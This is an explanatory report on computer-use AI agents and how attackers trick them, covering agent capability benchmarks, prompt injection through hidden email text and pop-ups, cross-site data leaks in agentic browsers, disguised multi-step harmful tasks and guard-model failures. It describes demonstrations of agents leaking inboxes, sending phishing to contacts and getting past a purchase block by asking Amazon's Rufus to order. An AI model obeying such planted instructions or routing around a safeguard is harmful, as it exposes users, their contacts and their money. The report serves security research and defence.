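# Computer-use agents and the risk that bad actors trick them into harmful actions: testing before release and the value of autonomy

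## What is a computer-use agent?

A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by reading a computer's screen and operating the mouse, keyboard or browser. The user types a request in ordinary language, such as "submit my travel expenses", and the agent opens the programs, fills in the forms and presses the buttons. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* announced one in October 2024, a public beta built on the company's Claude model. OpenAI followed three months later with Operator and a safety report, *Operator System Card* (2025). An agent that can book a flight can also send money or hand over files, so bad actors have a reason to trick it. A bad actor is anyone who wants to make the agent do harm, whether an outsider or the agent's own user.

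Many such products were available by the end of 2026. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a paper from XLANG Lab, which builds tests for these agents, names Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw, all of which browse the web, manage files, run code and operate desktop programs. In October 2026, the code editor Cursor became able to click and type in any application on the developer's machine, according to the French article *Cursor peut désormais contrôler votre ordinateur*. In November, Google added computer use to its Gemini app for Mac. Google's *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* describes an agent that works in a background window while the user does something else. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta already had similar features, according to The News International's *Google adds AI-powered computer use to Gemini app on macOS*.

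### The working loop

The model inside the agent never touches the machine. It takes in text and images and produces text, and a separate program turns that text into clicks. The developer documentation from Anthropic walks through the process with a request to save a picture of a cat to the desktop:

1. The program sends the model the user's request and tells it that a screen, mouse and keyboard are available.
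2. The model replies with an action, for instance a request for a screenshot or a click at a given position.
3. The program carries out the action and captures the result, usually as a new screenshot.
4. The program sends that result back to the model, which chooses the next action.

The last two steps repeat without input from the user until the model replies with text instead of requesting an action. The first version let the model click, type, press key combinations, move the pointer and take screenshots, and a version from January 2025 added scrolling, dragging and waiting. To click, the model has to give a position in pixels, and Anthropic found that training Claude to count pixels accurately was critical. The model receives no information about what happens between screenshots, so it can miss a notification that appears and vanishes.

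*A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, a Microsoft study (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025), divides the agent's loop into perception, context integration, reasoning, action and feedback. Context integration matters most for security because the agent merges the screenshot with the user's instructions and the task history at this stage. Text from a stranger's web page therefore ends up in the same input as the user's request, which a bad actor can exploit.

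If a chatbot's answer is wrong or malicious, a person still has to read it and act on it before anything happens in the world, whereas a computer-use agent can act directly, for example by sending an email.

Other AI agents act through tools that programmers wrote for them. A calendar tool, for example, might have one field for the date and another for the title, and let the agent do nothing except add entries. Anthropic described computer use as a reversal of this approach, because the model now fits the tools people already use, whereas developers used to make tools fit the model. A computer-use agent can operate nearly any program, since nearly all of them have an on-screen interface. But controlling a mouse doesn't come with the built-in limits of a calendar tool, so an agent with a browser can also open the user's bank account.

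In practice the two approaches mix. OSWorld-MCP (2025) is a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, for agents that can either operate the screen or call tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common connection standard. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives its agent a command line alongside the mouse and keyboard. Even without a special set-up, many models tend to use code rather than click when both are available. XLANG Lab found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and files, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort about evenly between these and the visible interface.

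### How capable the agents have become

Early computer-use agents performed poorly. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a real desktop, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9% in October 2024. The next-best model of its kind scored 7.7%, and Anthropic put human performance at 70–75%. In January 2025, OpenAI's Operator struggled with basic tasks. OpenAI observed that it nearly always read long random strings off the screen instead of copying and pasting them, and so got them wrong.

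By mid-2026, the leading models had passed that human range on OSWorld-Verified, a later edition of the test. R&D World (2026) lists June scores of 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 85.0% for Claude Fable 5. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, lists August scores of 86.0% for Fable 5 and 90.2% for the top system on the full board.

Those tasks typically take a person only about two minutes, though. XLANG Lab's OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has 108 longer tasks that take a person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It must follow a written policy, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges, recover the employee's details from an old report, react to an email that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

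Tasks in OSWorld 2.0 have about 27 checkpoints on average, and the benchmark produces two scores. Full completion counts a task only if the agent passes every checkpoint, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, while the partial score gives credit for the checkpoints the agent passed. In the original paper, Claude Opus 4.8 came first with 20.6% full completion and a partial score of 54.8%.

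Newer models do much better. The table draws on three sources: Snorkel AI's leaderboard, *OSWorld 2.0*, as of 23 November 2026; a list that Steel compiled mostly from developers' own reports, as of 27 November; and OpenAI's September launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. Snorkel AI helped to build the benchmark.

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Source and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab, June 2026 |
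| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 39.3% | 69.6% | Snorkel AI; Meta's own figures are 32.0% and 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI, maximum effort |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI, maximum effort |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Steel, from Anthropic; modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI; only tasks that work offline |
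| Gemini 4 Argon | not given | 69.2% | Steel, from Google; only tasks that work offline |

Steel warns that the June and August releases of the benchmark differ in both tasks and grading, so the rows are not a ranking. That difference may explain why Opus 5 appears twice at the same setting with scores thirteen points apart, though Snorkel AI gives no reason. The list also has no row for the model in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which came out on 9 November. Read cautiously, the list suggests that the best agents of late 2026 finish between a third and a half of these tasks. They also make substantial progress on the rest. Opus 5's two entries imply that it earns between 54% and 60% of the credit on the tasks it fails to finish.

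Task length was the main obstacle for the models of June 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. XLANG Lab traced the failures to agents that lost track of constraints, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check the result. The agents spent under 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing errors. These runs involved no attacker, but an agent that seldom checks its work seems unlikely to notice that someone has misled it.

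The low completion rates are only slightly reassuring, because the leading models score above 80% on tasks that take a person a minute or two, about as long as it takes to forward a file or approve a payment.

### What the agent can reach

The threat model of Jones and colleagues assumes an agent that works inside a session the user has already opened, with no fresh login between one task and the next. On an ordinary personal computer that can put a good deal within reach:

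- open browser tabs and whatever they display, including an employer's internal systems;
- every account the user has signed in to, because the browser keeps a small file (a cookie) that tells a website the password check has already taken place;
- documents, photos and downloads in any folder the agent can open;
- card numbers and other payment details that the user has saved in the browser or with a shop.

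The agent therefore acts with the user's authority. When it presses "pay", the bank receives a valid instruction from a valid session. Jones and colleagues point out that the systems receiving these instructions cannot reliably tell the user's actions from the agent's, so after an incident the agent's actions may appear in the records as the user's.

How much of this an agent can access depends on its set-up. In a September 2025 copy of its documentation, Anthropic advised developers to run the agent on a separate virtual machine with minimal privileges, keep login details away from it and restrict it to a list of approved websites. Gemini for Mac works only in the apps its user selects and pauses for logins and payments, according to Appleosophy's *Google’s Gemini App for Mac Can Now Control Desktop Apps*. But there is also commercial pressure to give agents more access. In the same week,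 Google made a feature that helps users log in to websites, buy things and book appointments more widely available, according to UA.News' *Google lets Gemini control apps on Mac*.

That pressure seems unlikely to go away. An agent can't file the expense claim in OSWorld 2.0 without the inbox, the bank records and the employee's personal details. Much the same is true of autonomy, which here means how much an agent does without asking its user or having someone watch. If a user has to approve every click, the agent saves them little or no work.

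### Where the trouble comes from

OpenAI sorted Operator's risks by which party might be "misaligned", a word AI researchers use for aims or behaviour that depart from what people intend. The user might ask for something harmful, the model might make a harmful mistake, or someone might have set up the website to work against the user.

The model makes mistakes fairly often. OpenAI ran Operator without its protections on 100 typical requests and counted 13 errors, 8 of which were easy to undo within minutes. The other 5 included an email sent to the wrong person and a medicine reminder set for the wrong date. XLANG Lab's agents made worse mistakes, such as publishing a secret access key along with some code. Nobody had tricked these agents, so these mistakes fall outside the subject of bad actors.

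Bad actors can trick a computer-use agent through prompt injection or disguised tasks. Prompt injection means planting instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The instructions may come from a hostile website, or from an outsider who plants them in a message or shared document on an honest one. In a disguised task, the agent's own user words a harmful request, or divides it into pieces, so that it looks harmless. For example, a swindler might present a batch of scam emails as routine customer notices.

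Honest mistakes are harder to separate from attacks than the three categories imply. OpenAI describes prompt injection as a case in which the model "mistakenly" follows untrusted instructions, so a model error is part of the attack. The attack differs from an honest mistake because somebody wanted the harm.

Developers look for these weaknesses through red teaming, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. OpenAI's own staff tested Operator first, followed by outside testers from twenty countries. Developers usually publish the results in a system card, a report released with a model that covers its abilities, tests and risks. For instance, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes evaluations that the company ran before release.

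The figure to look for in such a report is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get the agent to do what the attacker wants. Testers can calculate it per attempt or per scenario, where a scenario combines a user's task, a setting and an attacker's goal. If they attack 10 scenarios 100 times each and 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 2%. If those 20 successes fall in 6 different scenarios, the rate per scenario is 60%. Both rates also depend on whether the safeguards were on. A safeguard is any protection around the model, such as a monitor, a request for confirmation or a limit on access.

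## How can a bad actor trick such an agent?

Outsiders use prompt injection because they can't type into the user's chat window. Users who want to misuse their own agent can type whatever they like, but the model may refuse, so they disguise the task. A defence against one method may not help against the other, because the model makes a different mistake in each case.

### A hidden instruction in an email

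In November 2025, Anthropic described a typical prompt injection. A user asks Claude to read recent emails and draft replies to any meeting requests. One email looks like a vendor inquiry but contains white text that the user can't see. The hidden text is an instruction to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before drafting the replies.

An attacker can easily place the instruction, since anyone can send an email. In the threat model of Jones and colleagues, the attacker can change only what the agent comes across, such as web pages, linked files, buttons or the error messages of other programs, and not the agent's software or the model inside it. Anthropic adds advertisements and embedded documents, and points out that attackers can also exploit the many actions a browser agent can take, from filling in forms to downloading files. Many legitimate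 websites let strangers post, so avoiding suspicious sites doesn't protect the user.

The agent opens the vendor's message because the user asked it to go through the inbox. If it reads the page's underlying code, it can read the text whatever its colour. An agent that works only from screenshots would probably miss white text, which is one reason attacks on such agents differ.

The model now has to decide whether the hidden sentence is just information in the email that requires no action, like the vendor's phone number, or a request to add to its list of jobs.

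If the model takes it for a request, it will plan to search for "confidential", open the results and forward them before going back to the meeting requests. None of these steps looks strange, because people often ask agents to search and forward mail. The agent carries out the steps one at a time, without needing the user's approval unless the developer has added a request for confirmation. The mail service accepts the forwarded messages because they come from the user's signed-in session.

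The user then receives the drafts they asked for. The forwarded emails may still be in the sent folder, but the user has no particular reason to look there.

An attack like this can fail at several points. A spam filter may catch the email, the model may detect the trick, or the agent may not be capable enough to complete the harmful action. Some researchers therefore count how often an agent attempts the action separately from how often it completes it.

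### Why the model mistakes data for instructions

The model receives the vendor's email in the same stream of text as the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and its own earlier reasoning. Developers insert labels to mark where each part comes from, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. The request to draft replies would carry a "user" label, and the email a "tool" label, which covers material from outside. The labels are also supposed to determine priority, so that the model puts the developer's instructions above the user's and treats tool output as information, never as instructions.

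The input contains marks showing where text came from, but the model doesn't reliably follow them. Ye and colleagues showed this with probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate which source the model assigns to a piece of text. They trained the probes on neutral web text, wrapping the same passages in each of five labels so that the probes could learn only from the label.

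The researchers then applied the probes to an ordinary conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. Without labels, the figure was 83%. When the researchers labelled the whole conversation as user text, the figure was still 85%, and the same passages registered as the user's words at only 2%. The model went by how the text sounded, and the labels had almost no effect.

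The vendor's email contains text that sounds like a user but carries a tool label. When Ye and colleagues tested this combination on several models, their probes gave only a 9–20% probability that the text was tool output. That probability would have been close to 100% if the models had relied on the label.

Attacks also succeed more often when the model is more confused in this way. The researchers made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak data and sorted them by how confused the model was before it produced any words. The attack worked in 2% of attempts in the least confused group and 70% in the most confused. This is only a correlation, but a related experiment makes it more plausible that the planted text works because it sounds like a source the model trusts. When the researchers rephrased the text to remove that resemblance but keep its argument, the success rate fell from 61% to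 10%.

Models do resist many planted instructions. Ye and colleagues also asked agents to summarise a web page that contained a plain command to leak a file. The command worked at most 2% of the time on every model except the small open model gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26% of the time. Why the others resisted is disputed. They may identify the text as part of a web page, which would let them ignore any command in it, however the attacker phrases it. Or they may only have learned what common attacks look like, in which case a new kind of attack may still work. The researchers think current defences mostly work in the second way. But their most detailed evidence comes from gpt-oss-20b, and probes need access to a model's internal activity, so it's less certain how well this explanation fits the largest commercial models.

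Jones and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by attacking working agents. The agents kept no record of where each piece of input came from, so once a stranger's instruction entered the plan, it looked like any other step.

### What changes when the input is a picture

A security filter can search an email for suspicious commands before the model receives it. A screenshot contains words only as pixels, so it has no text to search. Jones and colleagues point out that an instruction on a banner or in a pop-up tooltip therefore gets past filters that handle only text.

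The labels also become less useful because a screenshot arrives as a single item containing the browser's own buttons, the website's text, advertisements and strangers' comments. The model has to judge from appearance which of these to act on, and an attacker can make an advertisement look like almost anything.

Some attacks don't need a written instruction. An attacker can cover one button with the image of another, so that the agent clicks a different button from the one shown. The page can also change between the agent's screenshot and its click.

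An attacker can't use invisible text against an agent that works from screenshots, because an instruction has to be visible to appear in one. A person at the desk could therefore notice it. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) argued in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* that this hardly matters if the agent is supposed to work with little or no supervision. They showed agents pop-ups that an experienced user would ignore and counted how often the agents clicked them.

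The study, published at the ACL conference in 2025, covered five models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents worked on 50 easy tasks from OSWorld and 72 from VisualWebArena, a similar benchmark for websites. Whenever the screen had room, the researchers added a pop-up with a phrase related to the user's task and an instruction to click. On average, the agents clicked in 86% of the steps where a pop-up appeared. The rate ranged from 62% to 100% across models and settings.

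These rates are per step, not per attempt or scenario, so an agent that clicks the same kind of pop-up ten times in a task counts ten times. The researchers also blocked the clicks from having any effect, so the study measured how easily the agents were distracted, but not whether an attacker could have got them to finish anything harmful.

The attacker in the main test also knew what the user had asked for, which a real attacker usually doesn't. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that knowledge with a guess based on the screen, the click rate fell to between 8% and 54%, depending on the setting. A generic virus warning worked 90% of the time on an agent that used only screenshots, but 1% of the time on one that also received text descriptions of a website's elements. Simple defences, such as telling the agent to ignore pop-ups, reduced the click rate by at most a quarter. All these figures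 are for models from 2024 and are now out of date.

#### VPI-Bench

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens after an agent clicks. Its 306 scenarios use imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. Each combines a harmless request from the user with a visible malicious instruction on the page. The instruction takes a form that a stranger could use, which is a pop-up advertisement on the first three sites, a chat message on Messenger and an email in the inbox. The attacker is assumed to know neither the user's request nor how the agent works.

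About 72% of the scenarios involve the user's own machine, such as its files, and the rest stay inside the browser. More than half combine stealing private information with an unauthorised action, such as deleting a file or sending a message. Three AI models judged each run by majority vote. The vote matched human judges 98% of the time on whether an agent had attempted the malicious task and 95% on whether it had completed it.

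The researchers tested two agents with full access to a computer, both built on Anthropic's framework, and six that could use only a browser, built on an open-source framework. Each cell of the table shows the share of scenarios in which the agent attempted the malicious task, followed by the share in which it succeeded. Both are averages over three runs, rounded to whole percentages.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messenger | Email |
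|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, full computer | 48 / 32 | 59 / 37 | 19 / 17 | 59 / 46 | 39 / 37 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, full computer | 6 / 4 | 18 / 12 | 1 / 0 | 54 / 51 | 46 / 45 |
| GPT-5, browser | 100 / 97 | 100 / 84 | 100 / 97 | 80 / 77 | 57 / 50 |
| GPT-4o, browser | 100 / 88 | 100 / 84 | 95 / 49 | 67 / 60 | 45 / 40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98 | 100 / 97 | 23 / 17 | 42 / 37 |
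| Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser | 100 / 97 | 100 / 84 | 95 / 84 | 87 / 73 | 57 / 47 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, browser | 100 / 74 | 98 / 86 | 100 / 88 | 63 / 53 | 50 / 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3, browser | 100 / 79 | 100 / 75 | 100 / 83 | 80 / 70 | 57 / 42 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears in the table twice, once as a browser agent and once in Anthropic's framework. On the imitation of Amazon, it completed every attack in the browser and about a third in the framework. Cao and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the protections Anthropic builds into its framework. Those protections are probably part of the reason, but the two kinds of agent faced different sets of scenarios. On Messenger, the order was reversed, with 17% in the browser and 46% in the framework, though Messenger accounts for only about 23 of the 306 scenarios, so a few runs can shift its percentages substantially.

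Results varied least on email, where every agent completed between 30% and 50% of the attacks. This included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had resisted nearly all the pop-ups on the shopping and news sites. That model explicitly recognised the attack in about two thirds of the scenarios on Booking.com and BBC News, but the two full-computer agents each did so in fewer than 16% of the email scenarios. An email containing a request is ordinary in an inbox, so it stands out less than a pop-up on a news site.

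The user's own request made an even larger difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the malicious task 97% of the time when it had to reply to emails, but only 17% of the time when it had to summarise them. Replying already involves sending messages, so an instruction that involves sending something fits in. If this holds for newer models, the kind of request in Anthropic's example is fairly dangerous, since drafting replies is close to sending them.

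The malicious message also remained effective whether VPI-Bench placed it at the start of the task or further along, for example as the last email in the inbox. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more vulnerable to the late version and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the early one. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, though context may well still affect how vulnerable agents are.

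### How an agent gets around the wall between websites

A planted instruction can do more damage if the agent can carry data from one website to another. Browsers have prevented websites from doing this on their own since 1995, when they introduced the same-origin policy, according to the University of Washington. Under this policy, an unsafe site open in one tab can't read the account balance on a bank's site open in another.

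An origin consists of three parts of a web address: the scheme (http or https), the host name (such as www.example.com) and the port number, which the browser usually fills in. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the origin of a page w as o(w) = (scheme, host, port). A script, a small program inside a web page, may read data from another page only if all three parts match. The http and https versions of the same page therefore have different origins.

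The browser's same-origin policy restricts scripts but not the user. A person can copy an account number from one tab and paste it into another, because browsers are designed on the assumption that users do this intentionally. An agent can move data in much the same way. It reads the bank's page, keeps the text in its history and can later type it into a form on a different site. The browser treats this as the user's own action. An attacker whose website can't read the bank's page with a script can therefore try to trick the agent into fetching the data instead.

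Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested how far this was possible in seven browsers with built-in or added agents. They built harmless test websites, some of which displayed a page from a different origin inside a frame, as many sites do with advertisements. In January and February 2026, they asked each agent to summarise pages, fill in text boxes and follow instructions on a page. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, appears twice because users can switch on its Agent Mode.

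| Browser | Reads a frame from another site | Types text at the user's request | Typed text when the page said so |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | yes | yes | yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | yes | yes | no |
| Claude for Chrome | yes | yes | no |
| Perplexity Comet | yes | yes, except passwords | no |
| ChatGPT Atlas, without Agent Mode | no | with permission | with permission |
| Brave Leo AI | no | no | no |
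| Edge with Copilot | no | no | no |
| Firefox AI Mode | no | no | no |

An attack works only if the agent can read the other site's data, can write it somewhere, and obeys the planted instruction. Atlas in Agent Mode met all three conditions, and the researchers made it pass data from one site to another. The theft worked in both directions, from the frame to the page around it and from the page to the frame. The University of Washington compares stealing from the page to an advertisement on an email site that steals information from the user's emails. Stealing from the frame is harder in practice because many websites with private data block other sites from displaying them in a frame.

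Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the first two conditions, and only the model's refusal to obey the page prevented the attack. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in such browsers the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Their injection attempts were deliberately simple, so the refusals don't show that a more skilled attacker would fail. But the successful test on Atlas also favored the attacker somewhat, since in the basic experiment the user asked the agent to do what the page said. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it didn't contain a complete prompt injection attack.

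Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome read passwords that the screen showed only as dots. Claude for Chrome could also run new scripts inside web pages, which the researchers considered the most dangerous ability. Firefox AI Mode was the safest browser and the least capable, because its agent received only the page's text to summarise and couldn't act on the page.

Wang and colleagues ran a fuller test in June 2026. In each run, the user had the agent handle private information on one site, such as a bank or an insurer, and then gave it an ordinary task on another site where an attacker had planted instructions. The pages were synthetic, and a run counted as a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the information the attacker wanted. Atlas with GPT-5.5 leaked data in 99 of 150 runs. Comet leaked data with each of the three models it ran on, although it had resisted a simpler test a few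 months earlier. The researchers ran each combination of websites only three times on these two browsers, so the total is more informative than the result for any single combination.

Researchers could run the open-source browser BrowserOS 100 times for each combination they tested. With GPT-5.4, its leak rate ranged from 3% to 100%. The rate was highest on imitation Google Forms, where the attacker controlled the whole page, and lowest on Reddit, where the attacker could only post.

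Some leaks didn't require an attacker. When a page contained a frame from another site and the user asked BrowserOS to fill a text box with a summary of everything, it copied private data from the frame into the box in every run. It could not detect that the frame was off limits. The researchers saw no leaks when the two sites were on separate pages and nobody had planted anything.

A bad actor can also trick an agent without planting an instruction, because the agent may remember a false statement but forget which website it came from. Roesner and Kohlbrenner give the example of a fake bank page with a false telephone number. The agent might recognise the fake when it visits the page, but when the user later asks for the bank's number, it may have lost track of which page the number came from.

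Restoring the separation between websites would not prevent attacks within a single site. In an experiment in *SPIDES* (2026), a direct message on a social network contained an instruction to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. The agent did so in all 25 runs. The address and the profile belonged to the same website, so a guard that enforced the same-origin policy on the agent never blocked the action.

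### When the user is the bad actor

In a disguised task, the model correctly identifies the user as the source of the instructions, and the agent is supposed to follow the user's instructions. Marking the source more clearly would therefore not help. The model has to work out what the instructions are for, which the user has good reason to hide.

The simplest trick is to give the agent a false purpose for a harmful task. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists several such purposes, including debugging, a security check and the maintenance of old software. A user can also divide the task into steps. Suppose an employee wants to take the company's customer list to a competitor. The agent might refuse a request to steal it, so the employee asks the agent to collect some files in a folder, compress the folder, upload it to a storage account and tidy up afterwards, all of which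 office workers do when they make a backup.

An outsider can also use steps that look harmless. Jones and colleagues describe agents that download, save and open a file, all ordinary steps, and end up running an attacker's program. But unlike the user, whom the agent already trusts, an outsider first has to get the agent to accept the instructions.

AgentHazard, released in April 2026, is a benchmark of 2,653 scenarios built on this idea. It covers ten kinds of harm, such as stealing data and destroying files, and ten ways of introducing or hiding the harmful aim. A typical scenario gives the agent a believable job, such as repairing software, with an unfinished file and a test the finished file must pass. The agent can pass the test only by producing something harmful. Feng and colleagues generated more than 8,000 candidate scenarios, discarded those that were incoherent or didn't run, and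 had AI models and then people review the rest.

The researchers ran the scenarios in three agent programs, including OpenClaw and Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. These programs work largely through files and typed commands, which many computer-use agents now use in preference to clicking. Claude Code running Qwen3-Coder, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, carried out the harmful task in 73.63% of the scenarios. The researchers did not test any Claude models.

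Other models in Claude Code carried out between 20.4% (Qwen2.5-72B) and 82.9% (GLM-4.6) of the harmful tasks. The program running the model also mattered. Qwen2.5-Coder carried out 57.8% of the harmful tasks in Claude Code, 64.1% in OpenClaw and 74.7% in the third program, IFlow. The same model can evidently be safer or more dangerous depending on the instructions, tools and permissions the program gives it.

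The 73.63% figure needs some caution for two reasons. The researchers used Qwen3-Coder to check which scenarios would run, which may have favoured scenarios that model could complete. Also, a single AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, decided whether each run was harmful. Neither point seems likely to account for most of the result, because several models that the researchers had not used to check the scenarios scored about as high or higher.

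In the benchmark, harm often became visible only after the first step. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the judge assessed the first step alone, then the first two, and so on. In IFlow, it found harm in 23.5% of the scenarios after one step and 67.6% after three. The figure rose from 29.9% to 68.1% in OpenClaw and from 33.5% to 45.0% in Claude Code. In two of the three programs, a test that stopped after the first step would have missed more than half of the harmful scenarios found after three.

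Feng and colleagues also tried four guard models, which are smaller AI models that classify text as safe or unsafe. The guards received descriptions of the steps before the agent acted, and none flagged more than 5% of the first steps. Approving each action separately therefore offers little protection against a divided task, because each action is acceptable on its own.

Showing the guards the whole sequence helped only slightly. The best guard, Meta's Llama Guard 3, flagged 27% of the complete sequences, and the three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 15–17%. The largest of those three did no better than the smallest, so the researchers suspect the problem is the guards' training. These guards saw only the descriptions, and one that could also see the agent's actions and their results might do better.

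Even a very good guard would have trouble catching the employee in the example, because a colleague making an honest backup would ask for the same steps in the same order. The only difference is who owns the storage account, and the agent would have to check that with someone other than the user.

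## What harmful actions could a tricked agent take, and how bad could they get?

A tricked agent can do almost anything its user could do at the keyboard. Before releasing Operator, OpenAI sorted actions by how much harm they could cause and how easily someone could reverse them. Ordering the wrong shoes does little harm because the user can return them. OpenAI considered share trading too risky and barred Operator from it.

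Attacks also differ in reach, the number of people that one attack can harm. An agent's own mistake usually affects one user, but an attacker can show the same instruction to thousands of agents. The table rates seven kinds of harmful action on all three measures. The entries on reversal and reach are judgements rather than measurements.

| Kind of action | Who suffers | Can anyone undo it? | Reach of one attack | Evidence |
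|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking private data | The user, their employer and the people who write to them | No, though the user can change stolen passwords | Everyone whose details the account holds | Demonstrated; attempts observed |
| Sending messages in the user's name | The recipients, and the user's reputation | Rarely | The user's contacts, and possibly their contacts | Demonstrated |
| Spending money | The user, or the bank or shop that refunds them | Often for card payments, seldom for cryptocurrency | One set of accounts per tricked agent | Demonstrated; attempts observed |
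| Deleting data | The user, or everyone who relies on a server | Only from a backup | From one person to all customers of a service | Demonstrated; attempts observed |
| Changing who has access | The user and their employer | Yes, but the attacker keeps whatever they copied | Everyone who shares the account or files | Demonstrated |
| Installing malicious software | The machine's owner, and perhaps others on the same network | Usually, by wiping the machine | From one machine to a whole network | Demonstrated |
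| Breaking into third parties' systems | People with no connection to the user | Depends on the damage | Potentially very many people | Conjectured for tricked agents |

"Demonstrated" means that researchers made a working agent take the harmful action. "Observed" means that someone planted an instruction for that kind of action on a live website, whether or not any agent obeyed. "Conjectured" means that neither of these applies.

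Many of the demonstrations come from Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. It presented them at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas in August 2026. The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* reports that Zenity found more than 20 flaws in browsers and extensions from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. The company's accounts of successful attacks are good evidence that a harm is possible. They are poor evidence of how often an attacker would succeed, because they give no attack success rate and Zenity benefits commercially from alarming results.

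### Leaking private data

In one demonstration, a user asked Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, to summarise an inbox that contained a single malicious email. The agent sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker and shared their entire Google Drive, according to Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*. The attack worked even in the mode where Claude is supposed to ask before acting. When a user asked Perplexity's browser, Comet, to accept a calendar invitation, Comet read files on the user's computer and sent them away. Microsoft's Edge leaked the user's entire browsing history.

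Another security company, LayerX, tested six products in June 2026, including ChatGPT Atlas, Comet and the Claude extension. All six copied a harmless text file, standing in for login credentials, from the user's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and sent it to the attacker. A malicious page had presented the theft as part of a game (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). LayerX warned that the same attack could target any site the user was signed in to.

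Stolen credentials give an attacker access to more accounts. The user can replace them, but can't make a copied medical letter private again. Other people wrote much of what is in an inbox, so a leak also exposes people who never chose to use an agent.

Some leaks don't depend on planted content. In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that another extension in the same browser could make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The attacker would first have to get the user to install that extension. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking.

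### Sending messages in the user's name

Zenity's best-known demonstration used ChatGPT Atlas, which the company considered the best-protected browser it had tested. The user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a thread on X. A comment the researchers had planted in the thread led Atlas to a malicious page. The agent then opened the user's WhatsApp account, read the contact list and sent every contact a phishing message, according to Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas*. Phishing means impersonating someone trustworthy to get people to click a link or give up information. These messages came from the user's own account, so recipients who checked the sender would have found nothing wrong.

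The message also asked each recipient to sign up for the newsletter, which could spread the attack further, as Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* describes. This resembles a computer worm, a program that copies itself between machines. The attack would keep growing only if enough recipients have a vulnerable agent sign up for them. If each user has 200 contacts, that means more than one recipient in 200.

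Zenity Labs described one tricked agent, not a chain of them. Gulf News also notes that few people had adopted AI browsers, partly because they are slow, so in August 2026 the attack would probably have died out. But the threshold of one in 200 is low, and agents are becoming more common. The attack also wouldn't need to spread from agent to agent if the first user had enough contacts. An attacker who tricked a company press office's agent could reach thousands of people in one step.

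### Spending money

In a second attack on Atlas, the agent put goods in the user's Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's, but stopped at the final purchase button every time. OpenAI had built this limit into the program's code, so the agent couldn't press the button however convincing the planted instruction was. The researchers spent a couple of days trying to get past the limit and failed.

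They then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order. Rufus did so and charged the user's card. OpenAI's safeguard had worked as designed, but it covered only one of the two ways to buy something on the site. Rufus had received a purchase request that appeared to come from the account holder, so it hadn't been tricked in the usual sense.

SC Media reported that Atlas got Amazon's Rufus to replace a cheap item with an Xbox. But according to Zenity Labs, the order was for a tablet, which Rufus wrongly described as an Xbox. Zenity Labs ran the test, so its account is more likely to be right.

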